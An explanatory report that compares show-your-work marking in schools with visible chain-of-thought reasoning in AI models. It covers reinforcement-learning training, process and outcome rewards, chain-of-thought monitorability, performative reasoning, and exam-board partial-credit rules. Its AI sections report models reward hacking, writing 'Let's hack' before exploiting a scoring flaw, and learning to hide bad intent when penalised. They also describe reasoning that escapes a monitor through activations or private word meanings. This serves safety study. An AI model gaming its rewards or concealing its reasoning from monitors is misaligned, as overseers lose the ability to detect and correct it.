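# What research on show-your-work grading reveals about performative reasoning

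## Written working in schools and visible reasoning in AI models

Show-your-work grading gives marks for the written steps between a question and its answer as well as for the answer itself. Teachers of mathematics and the sciences use it from primary school to university. A familiar side effect is that some students learn to write steps that earn marks without understanding them. Developers of AI systems have faced a related problem since about 2024. Their strongest language models, which produce text by predicting it a fragment at a time, write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, and people read those passages to find out how the model reached its answer. Sometimes the model reached its answer in a different way from the one the passage describes, which makes the written reasoning performative.

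This report uses the same terms for schools and AI models. Working means the steps a student or model writes between a question and its answer. A marker is the person or program that scores the answer or the working, such as a teaching assistant or a short script with an answer key.

### Why teachers ask for working

Physics teachers have written about this more explicitly than most, probably because physics problems tend to have numerical answers that students can reach by bad methods. Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, describe the usual bad method. A beginner looks for an equation from an example problem that seems to match, puts in the quantities and does the algebra, which teachers call "plug and chug". A physicist starts by asking which fundamental principles the question involves. Both may get the same number, so a teacher who sees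 only the number cannot tell the two approaches apart.

Henderson and colleagues give three reasons for asking students to write down more than that, one of which is that it helps them learn. Students who have to state which principle applies, and why, must first find one, and doing this every week gives them practice at reasoning in the order an expert would. Marshman, Sayer and colleagues (2021) point out in *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* that students can also go back to a written solution and learn from it, which they can't do with three unexplained equations.

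Teachers also ask for working so that they can diagnose mistakes. A student who gets the wrong speed at the bottom of a swing may have made a calculator error or may believe that energy conservation does not apply to swings, and students who make these mistakes need different help. Working lets the teacher see which mistake the student made and write feedback that addresses it.

The remaining reason, which has less to do with teaching, is that justifying an answer is part of physics. Physicists explain what happens by deducing it from general principles and stated assumptions, and they do so publicly so that others can criticise and test the argument. A correct number without that argument is therefore incomplete, roughly as a theorem is without a proof.

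The text has to meet a different requirement for each of these purposes. If the purpose is learning, the working succeeds as long as the student thinks while writing it, even if nobody reads it. If the purpose is scientific argument, a student can guess the answer, build a valid derivation afterwards and still hand in good physics. Diagnosis is more demanding because it works only when the page records what the student actually thought.

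Teachers give marks for working because asking for it is not enough. Students respond much more to how a course grades them than to what the instructor tells them, and Henderson and colleagues repeat the "zeroth law of education": "if you don't grade for it, they don't learn it". Marshman and colleagues report similar advice from their field, which is to grade so that students have to show evidence of understanding by explaining how they solved the problem. One way to do this is partial credit, which gives marks for some of the working when the answer is wrong or incomplete. The advice depends on students adapting to whatever earns marks, which can also lead them to write working for the marks rather than to show how they reasoned.

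### How a reasoning model comes to write its working

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has just written, so writing out steps can help it. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI research institute, uses the example of counting the pamphlets in boxes of several sizes. If the model first writes that four boxes of 250 make 1,000, it can use that 1,000 in later steps instead of having to get the total in one go. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought.

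In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which passes information through a fixed stack of layers for each token. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, a long enough calculation will run out of layers. The model can return a result from the top of the stack to the bottom only by writing it down and reading it again.

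People first got models to write chains of thought by prompting them with phrases such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. They use reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of this training, including the procedure for its model R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

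1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer and writes 16 separate attempts at it, each with working and then an answer. The choice of tokens is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A marker scores every attempt. Here the marker is a set of rules: a program compares the final number with the answer key or, if the task was to write code, runs the code against tests. The attempt also scores for putting its reasoning between the right tags.
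3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group of 16.
4. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. The next round uses new questions, 32 at a time, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds.

The formula for comparing an attempt with its group subtracts the group's mean score from the attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and score 1 while the other 12 score 0, leaving aside the points for tags. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a push of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Correct attempts get a stronger push when they are rarer. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, their scores don't differ,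 so the model can't learn from the comparison. Other terms in the full formula keep the model from changing too much at once.

The program checks only the final answer, but when that answer is correct, training makes every token of the attempt more likely, including the working. Habits such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end therefore become more common if they tend to appear in correct attempts. A pointless habit can spread the same way if it happens to appear in those attempts too. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked solutions to copy before this training, although the underlying model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing.

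### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps

An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on the final answer or result. A process reward depends on the steps of the reasoning. A small problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) can illustrate the difference. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator, *x*? The answer is 14, since 14/35 is 2/5. Here are three invented attempts.

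| Working | Answer | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, so 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, so *x* = 14 | 14 | Full | Every step scores well |
| *x*/(3*x* + 7) = 2/5, so 5*x* = 6*x* + 14, so *x* = −14; drop the minus sign | 14 | Full | The opening equation and the dropped sign score badly |
| *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, so 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, so *x* = −14 | −14 | None | Every step scores well except the last |

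The attempt with two cancelling mistakes reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, which Lightman and colleagues call a false positive. A marker with only an answer key will always pass it. A teacher would give partial credit to an attempt like the one that ends in −14.

Checking each step of a solution takes more work than checking its answer. Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They then trained a second model to predict whether a step is correct, and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60, while a single step at 0.1 keeps the score at or below 0.1. They used these scores to choose among finished solutions and did not train the solution-writing model on them, but a developer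 can use the same kind of score in reinforcement learning as a process reward.

A marker of this kind judges text, so the model under training may exploit it by writing whatever text scores well. DeepSeek chose not to use learned markers of either sort on reasoning problems because it had seen models raise their scores without doing the task better, which is known as reward hacking.

In practice developers mix rewards for the answer with rewards for the working, and may reward the working only slightly. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so for the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language. DeepSeek also scored both the reasoning and the answer for harmlessness, but scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning. Neither the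 language reward nor the harmlessness score checks whether a step is valid, but both influence what the model writes in its reasoning.

### Why developers read the chain of thought

A teacher reads working to find out where a student went wrong, and developers read a model's reasoning for much the same purpose. Their systems now act as agents that run code, browse the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things an overseer might hope to catch. The overseer is usually another AI model, which reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan.

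Models can be surprisingly frank in their chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues describe models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how they were scored, and a model that explained it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. Chains of thought have also helped researchers notice when a test was broken or when a model had recognised that it was being tested.

Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's chain of thought can predict or detect what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it more broadly, to include any evidence a monitor might use, such as the model's actions and internal activity. It also treats monitorability as a property of the model and its monitor together, since a more capable monitor will get more out of the same text. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill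 and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide monitorability into five conditions. The model must write a chain of thought and need it for complex reasoning. The text must be in readable human language, and it must be faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning that actually produced the answer. The monitor must catch the harmful behaviour, and reading the text must add something beyond watching the model's actions alone. They arrange the conditions as a chain because failing an early one makes the later ones pointless.

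OpenAI monitors the full chains of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model inside the company, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Why many developers leave it unrewarded

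Many developers try not to penalise a model for writing that it is about to cheat. The model can escape such a penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and a marker that looks for incriminating sentences scores both the same. If cheating also raises the score for the answer, the model scores highest by cheating without saying so. Davies and Bearman therefore warn that penalties on the content of a chain of thought create pressure to hide bad intentions while behaving as before.

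The alternative is to leave the chain of thought ungraded and reward only the output that follows it. OpenAI compares an ungraded chain of thought to a private space where the model can think without punishment. Korbak and colleagues argue that when only the outcome is rewarded, training shapes the working only through its contribution to a good answer, so the model has no separate incentive to make the working look good.

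The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, advises against training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. It stops short of recommending that companies publish them, on the grounds that an audience would create pressure to tidy them up.

This is a default, and its supporters allow that there may be exceptions. The same brief says that rewarding good steps might turn out to be the right approach even if it somewhat reduces monitorability. Korbak and colleagues can imagine a developer accepting a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment, meaning how well the model's goals match what people intend. The default is also hard to keep. Training a model to give pleasant answers can also affect its reasoning, because largely the same weights produce both. Developers can also break the default by accident.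 Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the developer Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for its Claude Mythos Preview model.

Physics-education researchers tell teachers to mark students' working, while many AI developers tell each other not to mark a model's. Both assume that a learner will move towards whatever scores well. I think they disagree mostly because they want the working for different purposes. Teachers already know the answer to the exam question, and they mark the working to change how students think. Developers often do want the model's answer, and they want the working as a record of how the model reached it, which marking is likely to distort.

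### What the marker can see

A physics instructor interviewed by Henderson and colleagues looked at a solution with the right answer and no explanation, and said it was hard to tell whether the student was "copying formulas out of a book or thinking". Asking for more working reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it, because a student can also copy explanations out of a book.

Like teachers marking written working, people who evaluate AI models see text and try to infer the thinking behind it. This inference can fail in two ways. Korbak and colleagues note that a chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning takes place in the model's internal activations, where readers of the text can't see it. A model could also use words in a private sense, so that the text helps produce the answer but readers learn nothing from it.

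According to Amii's explainer, we can usually assume that a person's words match their thoughts when they think out loud, but we cannot assume this of a language model. That seems too generous to people, at least when they are earning marks for their words. A researcher can, however, delete part of a model's chain of thought or insert a mistake, restart the model from the altered text, and see whether the answer changes. A teacher cannot change a line in a half-finished solution and have the student carry on as if nothing had happened.

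## What performative reasoning is and what it is confused with

People use the term "performative reasoning" for at least three ways that written working can misrepresent how its writer reached an answer. The writer may have settled on the answer before writing the working, copied the working from a pattern without understanding it, or shaped it to please the marker. All three can occur on the same page, but it is useful to separate them because they have different causes, and a teacher or developer who fixes one may not fix the others.

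### Four students and a rectangle

Suppose four students have a worksheet problem about a rectangle that is 4 cm longer than it is wide and has an area of 96 cm², and they have to find its width. All four hand in the same solution: *w*(*w* + 4) = 96, so *w*² + 4*w* − 96 = 0, so (*w* + 12)(*w* − 8) = 0, so *w* = 8, since a width can't be negative.

Marta ran through pairs of numbers that multiply to 96, noticed that 8 and 12 differ by 4, and had the answer in a few seconds. She wrote the equation afterwards because the teacher gives marks for one. Owen found a worked example in his notes about a rectangle 2 cm longer than it is wide, with an area of 48 cm², and copied its steps using the new numbers. Dev saw the 8 on a neighbour's paper and worked backwards from it to the question. Hanne didn't know how to begin, so she wrote *w* for the width and *w* + 4 for the length, saw that she could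 multiply them, and worked out each line from the one before.

We can ask whether the text helped produce the answer, whether the method would still work if the problem changed, and whether the text would differ if nobody marked it. To change the problem, we could make the rectangle's length 4 cm more than *twice* its width and keep the area the same, which gives a width of 6 cm.

| Student | Did the text help produce the answer? | Would the method survive the change? | Would the text differ if nobody marked it? |
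|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | No | Yes, she tries pairs again and finds 6 and 16 | Yes, she would just write "8" |
| Owen | Yes, he needed every line | No, he gets 8 again | Probably not, as he has no other way to an answer |
| Dev | No | No, unless he sees the new answer too | Yes, he would have no reason to write it |
| Hanne | Yes | Yes | Only in neatness |

These questions can have different answers for the same student. A teacher who cared only whether the writing helped the student solve the problem would approve of Owen and disapprove of Marta, who understands the problem much better than he does. Changing the problem shows that only Marta and Hanne understand it, but it doesn't show that Marta's page is a poor record of what she did.

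Owen is the awkward case, since what he wrote did lead him to the answer. His working is still performative because a reader assumes each line follows from the one above, and Owen didn't derive his lines that way. *Studenting*, a paper on homework by Liljedahl and Allan, describes this pattern, called mimicking, in which the student decides what to write in line N by looking at line N of the worked example more than at line N − 1 of his own work.

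Pleasing the marker differs in that it concerns why the text looks as it does, so it can occur alongside real reasoning. Suppose Hanne first tried a width of 10, got an area of 140, and rubbed the attempt out because the mark scheme gives no marks for guesses. The lines she kept still produced her answer, but she chose which ones to keep to suit the marker.

A little evidence from real classrooms also suggests that mimicking a method and trying to please the marker are distinct behaviours. Liljedahl and Allan interviewed 100 students about homework. In classes where homework earned marks, 14 of 60 students had cheated on it, compared with 1 of 40 in classes where it didn't. Mimicking was about equally common in both groups. The samples are small, as Liljedahl and Allan acknowledge, but this is what we'd expect if students cheat mainly for marks and mimic mainly because they have no other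 method.

### Unfaithfulness, lying and tidying up

Working can be unfaithful without being performative. If Hanne had seen the 8 on Dev's page halfway through and rechecked a sign because of it, her derivation would still be her route to the answer, but it would omit something that influenced her. Working can also be faithful even if it is written after the answer is found. If Marta had solved the quadratic in her head and then written down the steps, her page would be an accurate report. Her actual page is performative because she tried pairs of numbers but wrote down algebra.

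A liar believes one thing and wants someone else to believe another. Dev may be lying, but Owen almost certainly isn't. When Liljedahl and Allan observed a student copying a worked example, the student explained openly, "This is how we do things in this class." Students can also deceive without showing any working. In the same lesson, two girls kept their heads down and their pencils moving without writing anything, and one pretended to erase a mistake. They were waiting for the teacher's solution because they didn't want to spoil their notes.

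Tidying is harder to separate from performance because it is accepted practice among experts. Brousseau, a French researcher who studied how children learn mathematics, describes in *Theory of didactical situations in mathematics* (2002) how a mathematician prepares a result for publication. She removes her errors and detours, hides her reasons for the direction she took, and looks for the most general setting in which the result holds. Readers can then check the result without repeating her search. Brousseau thinks this work is essential.

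A published proof is honest because its readers know to take it as an argument that the theorem is true, not as a record of how the mathematician found it. Marta's page is likewise fine if her teacher wants a valid derivation, but misleading if her teacher wants to find out how she thinks. So whether a tidy page is performative depends partly on what its reader reasonably takes it for. This matters for AI because developers who monitor a chain of thought want a record of how the model reached its answer.

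### The same questions for a model

A reasoning model given the rectangle problem may have been trained on so many similar problems that its activations already encode "8" before it writes a word, which puts it in Marta's position. Like Owen, it may reproduce a familiar solution pattern that happens to fit. If the prompt mentions that the answer is 8, it may write a derivation that arrives there, like Dev. Or it may need the written lines to carry intermediate results, as Hanne did.

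Researchers can more easily find out whether the written reasoning helped a model than whether it helped a student, because they can cut short or alter the model's chain of thought. Giving a model a changed problem works much as it does in school, but researchers need to take more care to make sure the problem is new, since the training data may contain thousands of similar ones.

The question about marking is harder to apply to a model. If the teacher announces that today's steps won't count, Marta stops writing them. A model's habits are in its weights, so to learn how marking shaped them, a developer would have to train two copies, one with its working scored and one without. A model may also write differently when its input suggests a test, so removing the marker on one occasion is a separate experiment from removing it in training.

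Another difference is that Marta wrote her steps for marks, whereas a model can write a page of redundant steps even if no marker ever scored what they said. This is because outcome rewards can reinforce any habit that happens to appear in successful attempts. Leaving the chain of thought ungraded therefore removes only one cause of performative reasoning.

None of these questions requires us to decide whether a model believes or intends anything, which is an advantage over asking whether it is lying.

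### What education researchers called it

Education researchers had several names for parts of performative reasoning long before language models. The broadest is "studenting", which Gary Fenstermacher, a researcher of teacher education, introduced in 1986 as a counterpart to teaching. It includes practising, reviewing and asking for help. He thought that how much students learn depends largely on how well they do these things. Allan (2017) points out in *Student Actions as a Window into Goals and Motives* that the emphasis had moved far from this by 1994, when Fenstermacher's examples included "psyching out" teachers, hiding boredom and working out what would be on the test.

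In *Studenting*, Liljedahl and Allan (2013) use the title word for everything students do in a learning situation, and call the part that subverts the teacher's intentions "gaming". "Gaming" suggests more cunning than some of their examples involve. In one, a student called Nadine neatly copies out the procedures her tutor dictates and believes she understands the material because she "did" the problems. Her teacher sees completed homework with all the working shown and believes the same thing, and neither is trying to fool the other.

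Brousseau's idea of the didactic contract explains how teachers and students can arrive at performative reasoning together. *Contrat didactique* (Balacheff, 2013) quotes Brousseau's short definition of the contract as "the rule of the game and the strategy of the didactical ...". Allan quotes a later, clearer version, in which the contract is the set of obligations that teacher and student place on each other, or believe they do, mostly without saying so. The teacher must set problems the student can be expected to solve, and the student must try to give what the teacher seems to want.

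*Les « effets » du « contrat didactique »* (Brousseau, 1983) introduced the didactic contract with a scene from Marcel Pagnol's play *Topaze*. A schoolmaster dictating to a weak pupil can't accept a bad mistake or simply give the spelling, so he pronounces the letters the pupil keeps missing. In the English version, "two lambs" becomes "te-woo lambs". The pupil can now write the right letters, but the task has changed from spelling to listening for hints.

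Brousseau thinks something similar happens whenever a teacher sets a second problem that resembles the first. Students reasonably look for the resemblance and reuse the old solution because they recognise that the teacher wants it, whether or not they see that it fits. Owen's page could come about this way. Allan connects this with what the mathematics educator John Mason calls didactic tension: the more clearly a teacher indicates the behaviour she wants, the easier it is for students to produce it without understanding. A detailed mark scheme for working would be an obvious example.

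Teachers can also be too generous, treating ordinary behaviour as evidence of advanced knowledge. Brousseau calls this the Jourdain effect, after a scene in Molière where a philosophy teacher solemnly reveals to his pupil what prose is. In Brousseau's example, a child moves yoghurt pots about as instructed, and the teacher says the child has discovered a Klein group, a structure from abstract algebra. Calling a model's output "thinking" because it contains the word "wait" risks the same mistake.

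The didactic contract explains less about students who don't mean to learn at all, which is why Liljedahl and Allan prefer the wider term. It also doesn't describe what students think when they copy. Vinner (1997), in *The pseudo-conceptual and the pseudo-analytical thought processes in mathematics learning*, names these thought processes. Pseudo-analytical thinking looks like working through a problem but relies on superficial similarity to a problem the student half remembers. Pseudo-conceptual thinking is an imitation of understanding a concept.

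I think Vinner's more useful contribution is to warn people who interpret such work against the "cognitive approach fallacy", which is analysing meaningless behaviour in the same way as meaningful behaviour. Suppose Owen ignores the word "twice" in the changed problem and writes *w*(*w* + 4) = 96. A conscientious teacher might conclude that he misunderstands the word and prepare a lesson to correct a belief he doesn't hold.

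### How the term reached AI research

In AI research, the term's meaning was at first close to Vinner's but later changed. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, asked whether a longer chain of thought means a model is working harder. They trained a fairly small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a log from A*, a standard search algorithm. The log lists every operation the algorithm performed, so its length measures how much work the maze requires. The model learned to write its own log, followed by a path through the maze.

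On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its logs tended to be longer on mazes where the real logs were longer. The researchers then gave it 100 grids with no walls, and it solved 5. On some of the easiest, it kept writing until it hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens without giving a valid path. On mazes built in another style, the length of its logs had no visible relation to difficulty. Palod and colleagues conclude that the earlier match in length came from approximate recall of the training data.

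This is Owen's failure, in which the pattern works only on problems that resemble the examples. The result is good evidence about a 380-million-parameter model trained only on mazes, but weaker evidence about the large reasoning models to which the paper extends its warning. The word "performative" is in the title, but the paper doesn't define it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) credit the term to Palod and colleagues. They define a chain of thought as performative when the model keeps producing text that reads as step-by-step reasoning without disclosing that it is already confident of its answer. They detect that confidence with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times.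 The probe's confidence in the model's final choice was over 90% throughout.

They contrast this with a question about what a line of Python code prints. The probe first gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2, and that probability rose to about 90% as the model went through the options. Then the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Boppana and colleagues count this as genuine reasoning, which seems right. The example also means that high confidence at one moment can't show that the rest of the text is redundant, because stopping the model just before the switch would have produced the wrong answer.

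Their explanation borrows from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are relevant, truthful, clear and no wordier than they need to be. Rewarding correct answers tends to favour relevance and truth but does little for brevity or clarity. A model trained this way will usually stay on topic but may still write for pages without mentioning that it reached its answer early. They acknowledge that this explains less about post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model gives plausible reasons for an answer that something else determined.

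Their definition fits Marta well, but it would not classify Owen's work as performative. He has no idea of the answer until he has copied most of the lines, so his confidence grows as he writes, as it does in genuine reasoning. The definition would also miss the guess that Hanne rubbed out to suit the mark scheme.

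## Partial credit and how students learn to collect it

Owen, who copied a worked example line by line, would get full marks for the rectangle problem. On the changed problem he starts from the wrong equation, but he might still earn a mark or two for solving that equation correctly. Exam boards deliberately give marks for parts of a solution, and they publish the rules, so students and teachers can find out which parts earn marks.

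### How exam boards mark working

GCSEs are the exams most pupils in England take at about 16. *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2H Higher Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), from the exam board AQA, divides marks into types. Students earn method marks for a correct method that could lead to the right answer, even if they then get the arithmetic wrong. They earn accuracy marks for correct results that follow from a correct method, though markers don't always need to see the method written down. Students can earn some method marks only if they have already earned an earlier one.

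Students earn follow-through marks for correct working after a mistake, so they lose marks for the mistake only once. In one question, students find *c* from 15 = 3² + *c* and then work out 7² + *c*. The correct values are 6 and 55. AQA gives the second method mark for 7² plus "their 6", meaning whatever value of *c* the student found, so a student who gets 5 and finishes with 54 still earns two marks out of three.

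Other penalties are small too. Students lose at most two marks for misreading a number and usually one for rounding too early. Pearson Edexcel (2024), another exam board, tells examiners that candidates must be "rewarded for what they have shown they can do" and should not lose marks for what they left out.

The rules vary more for a correct answer with no working. At AQA, such an answer usually earns nothing if the question asks for working and generally earns full marks if it doesn't.

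Advanced Placement (AP) Calculus, which American school students can take for university credit, is stricter by default. The instructions in College Board's *AP Calculus AB Free-Response Questions* (2026) warn that answers without supporting work "will usually not receive credit". One exception is a question in College Board's *AP Calculus AB/BC 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025) that asks for an area and gives one point for setting up the right integral and another for the answer, 5.137. Students can earn the answer point without showing any working because they can evaluate the integral on a calculator. But when students estimate a rate of change from a table, they earn the answer point only if they also write out the subtraction and the division. According to Math Medic's *Still Staying Out of the Gray Zone*, an account for AP teachers, markers used to call unsupported answers "bald" and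 mostly gave them zero.

### One question marked three ways

Suppose a price rises by 20% to 84, and students have to find the original price. The rise multiplied the original by 1.2, so the answer is 84 ÷ 1.2 = 70. One student sets up the right calculation but divides incorrectly, writing 84 ÷ 1.2 = 72. Another uses the wrong method, taking 20% off the new price, and writes 84 × 0.8 = 67.2. A third writes only "70".

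An answer-only marker checks only the final number. To credit the method too, we can adapt AQA's scheme for a similar question and give one mark for 1.2 or 120%, one for 84 ÷ 1.2, and one for the answer, 70.

*A Multi-Instructor Study of Assessment Techniques in Engineering Mechanics Courses* (Averill, Roccabianca and Recktenwald, 2019) describes a stricter alternative used in an engineering course at Michigan State University. A correct answer with a complete and clear solution earns 100%. A wrong answer earns 80% if it would have been right but for one or two minor errors, such as a slip in arithmetic or units. An answer with a conceptual error earns zero, however much of the rest is correct.

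| What the student writes | Answer only | Method marks (out of 3) | Michigan State rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 ÷ 1.2 = 70 | Full | 3 | 100% |
| 84 ÷ 1.2 = 72 | None | 2 | 80% |
| 84 × 0.8 = 67.2 | None | 0 | 0% |
| 70 | Full | 3, or usually 0 if the question asked for working | Probably 0% |

The last entry is a guess, because the rubric has no row for a correct answer without working. But the top score requires a supporting solution, so 70 with no working can't earn it.

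Method marks and the Michigan State rubric nearly agree here, but they differ when a student gets part of the method right. A student who multiplies instead of dividing writes 84 × 1.2 = 100.8, which can't be the original price because the price went up to 84. The line still earns one method mark out of three because it contains 1.2, while the more plausible-looking 67.2 earns none.

In AQA's own question, 2,200,000 is what remains after a 12% reduction, so students should divide it by 0.88 to find the original number. Markers still give a method mark for "88% of 2 200 000". A student who has learned to subtract the percentage from 100 and write down the result, whatever the question is about, can collect that mark.

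In the same question, a wrong method can also lead to the right answer. Increasing 2,200,000 by 12% gives 2,464,000, which rounds to the correct answer of 2.5 million. A student who shows this working gets only one mark out of three, for writing the number in the required form. If the question didn't ask for working, a student who used the same method on a calculator and wrote down only the final answer would get all three.

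### The case for partial credit

An answer-only marker gives zero to both the student who wrote 72 and the student who wrote 67.2, although only one of them misunderstands percentages. Partial credit is fairer to the student who understands them. The Michigan State rubric keeps this advantage by giving 80% for slips, so its designers and the exam boards disagree mainly about how to mark solutions that contain a conceptual mistake.

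Answer-only marking can also be too generous. Ardister, Recktenwald and Roccabianca (2024), in *Paper or Silicon*, had 16 Michigan State students type their answers into a computer, which marked each one immediately and allowed several more tries. The researchers then marked the students' written work by hand. On a problem about stress in a beam, four students earned marks from the computer but zero by hand. One of them had drawn the forces wrongly and made a sign error that cancelled the mistake. Only three students got full marks from the computer, and two of them got zero by hand. One problem and a handful of students can't show how often answer-only marking goes wrong, but the problem was short, and the researchers had expected cancelling errors to be rare on it.

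Some evidence also suggests that partial credit measures real knowledge. Slepkov (2013), in *Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique*, tested this on a multiple-choice physics final at a Canadian university. Students scratched a coating off the answer they chose to find out whether it was right. If it was wrong, they could try again, and a correct second choice earned 30% of the marks. The top 15 students earned 65% of the partial credit open to them and the bottom 15 earned 39%, while guessing would earn about 33%. Without partial credit, 10 of the 49 students would have failed the exam.

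In *A comparison of integrated testlet and constructed-response question formats*, Slepkov and Shiell (2014) ranked students on their first choices alone, so that partial credit could not itself help put students at the top. Across four exam papers, the top half of the class earned 50–64% of the available partial credit and the bottom half earned 35–47%. The difference was statistically significant on three of the four papers.

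This supports partial credit in general more than it supports marks for written working. A student with a scratch card earns credit only by eventually choosing the right answer, whereas a written solution can earn credit without reaching it. Slepkov mentions an old name for this difficulty, the "dead-mouse problem", in which a solution contains many correct ingredients but is still unacceptable as a whole.

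Slepkov and Shiell also took eight written physics problems, made a multiple-choice version of each, and measured how strongly students' scores on each question correlated with their scores on the rest of the exam. The average correlation was 0.61 for the written versions and 0.50 for the multiple-choice ones. So the written questions, which gave partial credit, separated stronger from weaker students slightly better, although eight pairs are too few to be confident of the difference.

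The marks were less reliable. Two markers scored every written answer, and on some questions one marker's average was 15 percentage points higher than the other's, including one question for which both had a detailed rubric. On one student's answer to another question, they differed by 73 points. The markers ranked students fairly consistently, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.95, but each student's actual mark depended partly on who marked it.

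A question can correlate well with the rest of the exam without testing understanding. If every question rewards well-chosen memorised solutions, students who are good at memorising will do well throughout, and every question will appear to separate strong students from weak ones.

### How students maximise partial credit

Averill and colleagues think this is roughly what happens in engineering courses. They conclude from informal classroom experiments and hundreds of conversations with students that many aim to "maximize partial credit", which they do in three steps:

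1. Memorise problems from homework, lectures or old exams.
2. Match each exam problem to the memorised one it most resembles.
3. Write out the memorised solution, adjusting it along the way so that it looks more relevant.

In an exam, students can mimic a worked example from memory. This works because markers often give credit for a "correct approach" without clearly defining one. If the memorised problem resembles the exam problem, the right equations will probably appear somewhere on the page, and the marker can't easily tell whether the student knew why they belonged there.

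In some Cornell University problems about twisting a shaft, described in *Effect of Mastery-graded Exams on Student Outcomes* (Ritz, Dimiduk and van Paridon, 2020), students have to recognise that balancing the forces isn't enough and that they also need to consider how far the shaft turns. A student who never recognises this can still earn substantial partial credit by writing down some equations for the forces and some for the turning.

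Averill and colleagues say students work hard and respond to grading incentives, and that the usual marking rewards them for "pretending that they know how to solve a problem". Their account of the strategy is plausible, but it is based on conversations, and they don't report how many students use it or how many marks it earns.

### The Michigan State experiment

Averill and colleagues tried to make the strategy useless in Mechanics of Materials, a course on how solid parts stretch, bend and twist under load, which students usually take in their second year. From 2016 to 2018, some sections (separate classes of the same course) used the 100/80/0 rubric while others kept conventional partial credit.

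| Instructor | Autumn 2016 | Autumn 2017 | Spring 2018 | Autumn 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 53, conventional | 107, conventional | – | 100, new |
| Y | 40, new | 86, new | – | 91, new |
| Z | 60, new | – | 125, new | – |

In the new sections, markers first scored each exam problem as right or wrong. Students then got full solutions, looked for their mistakes, and could appeal in writing for the 80% if they could show a mistake was minor. The instructors wrote fresh problems for every exam so memorised solutions would be less useful.

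All sections in a given semester took the same final exam, with new questions each semester. The instructors wrote and marked the finals as a team, using the new rubric for everyone. Average scores out of 100 were about 15 to 30 points higher in the new sections than in the conventional ones, and medians were 21 to 31 points higher. Averill and colleagues equate this difference to one and a half to three letter grades.

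To check whether Y and Z were just better teachers, X switched to the new model in autumn 2018. X's students then averaged 19 to 25 points more than X's earlier classes, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of Y's students that semester. This comparison uses different students and exam questions, but it makes it unlikely that differences between the teachers explain most of the gap.

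### How much of the gain came from the marking

The experiment is much less informative about *which* change helped, because the new sections differed from the old ones in several ways at once:

- Students had two or three attempts at each midterm exam and kept their best score for each part. This made ten or twelve sittings in a semester, compared with two midterms in the conventional sections.
- The instructors set homework but didn't collect or mark it.
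- They taught a written procedure for each type of problem, called a Compass, with steps such as drawing the structure, replacing each support with the forces it exerts, and labelling the dimensions.

Any of these could raise scores without a change in marking. Students sat an exam most weeks, and Averill and colleagues suspect that this practice played a large part. They advise against stricter marking on its own, which they expect would "send a shock wave through the system". They credit higher standards together with more practice and the Compass, which is a more careful claim than saying that partial credit was holding students back.

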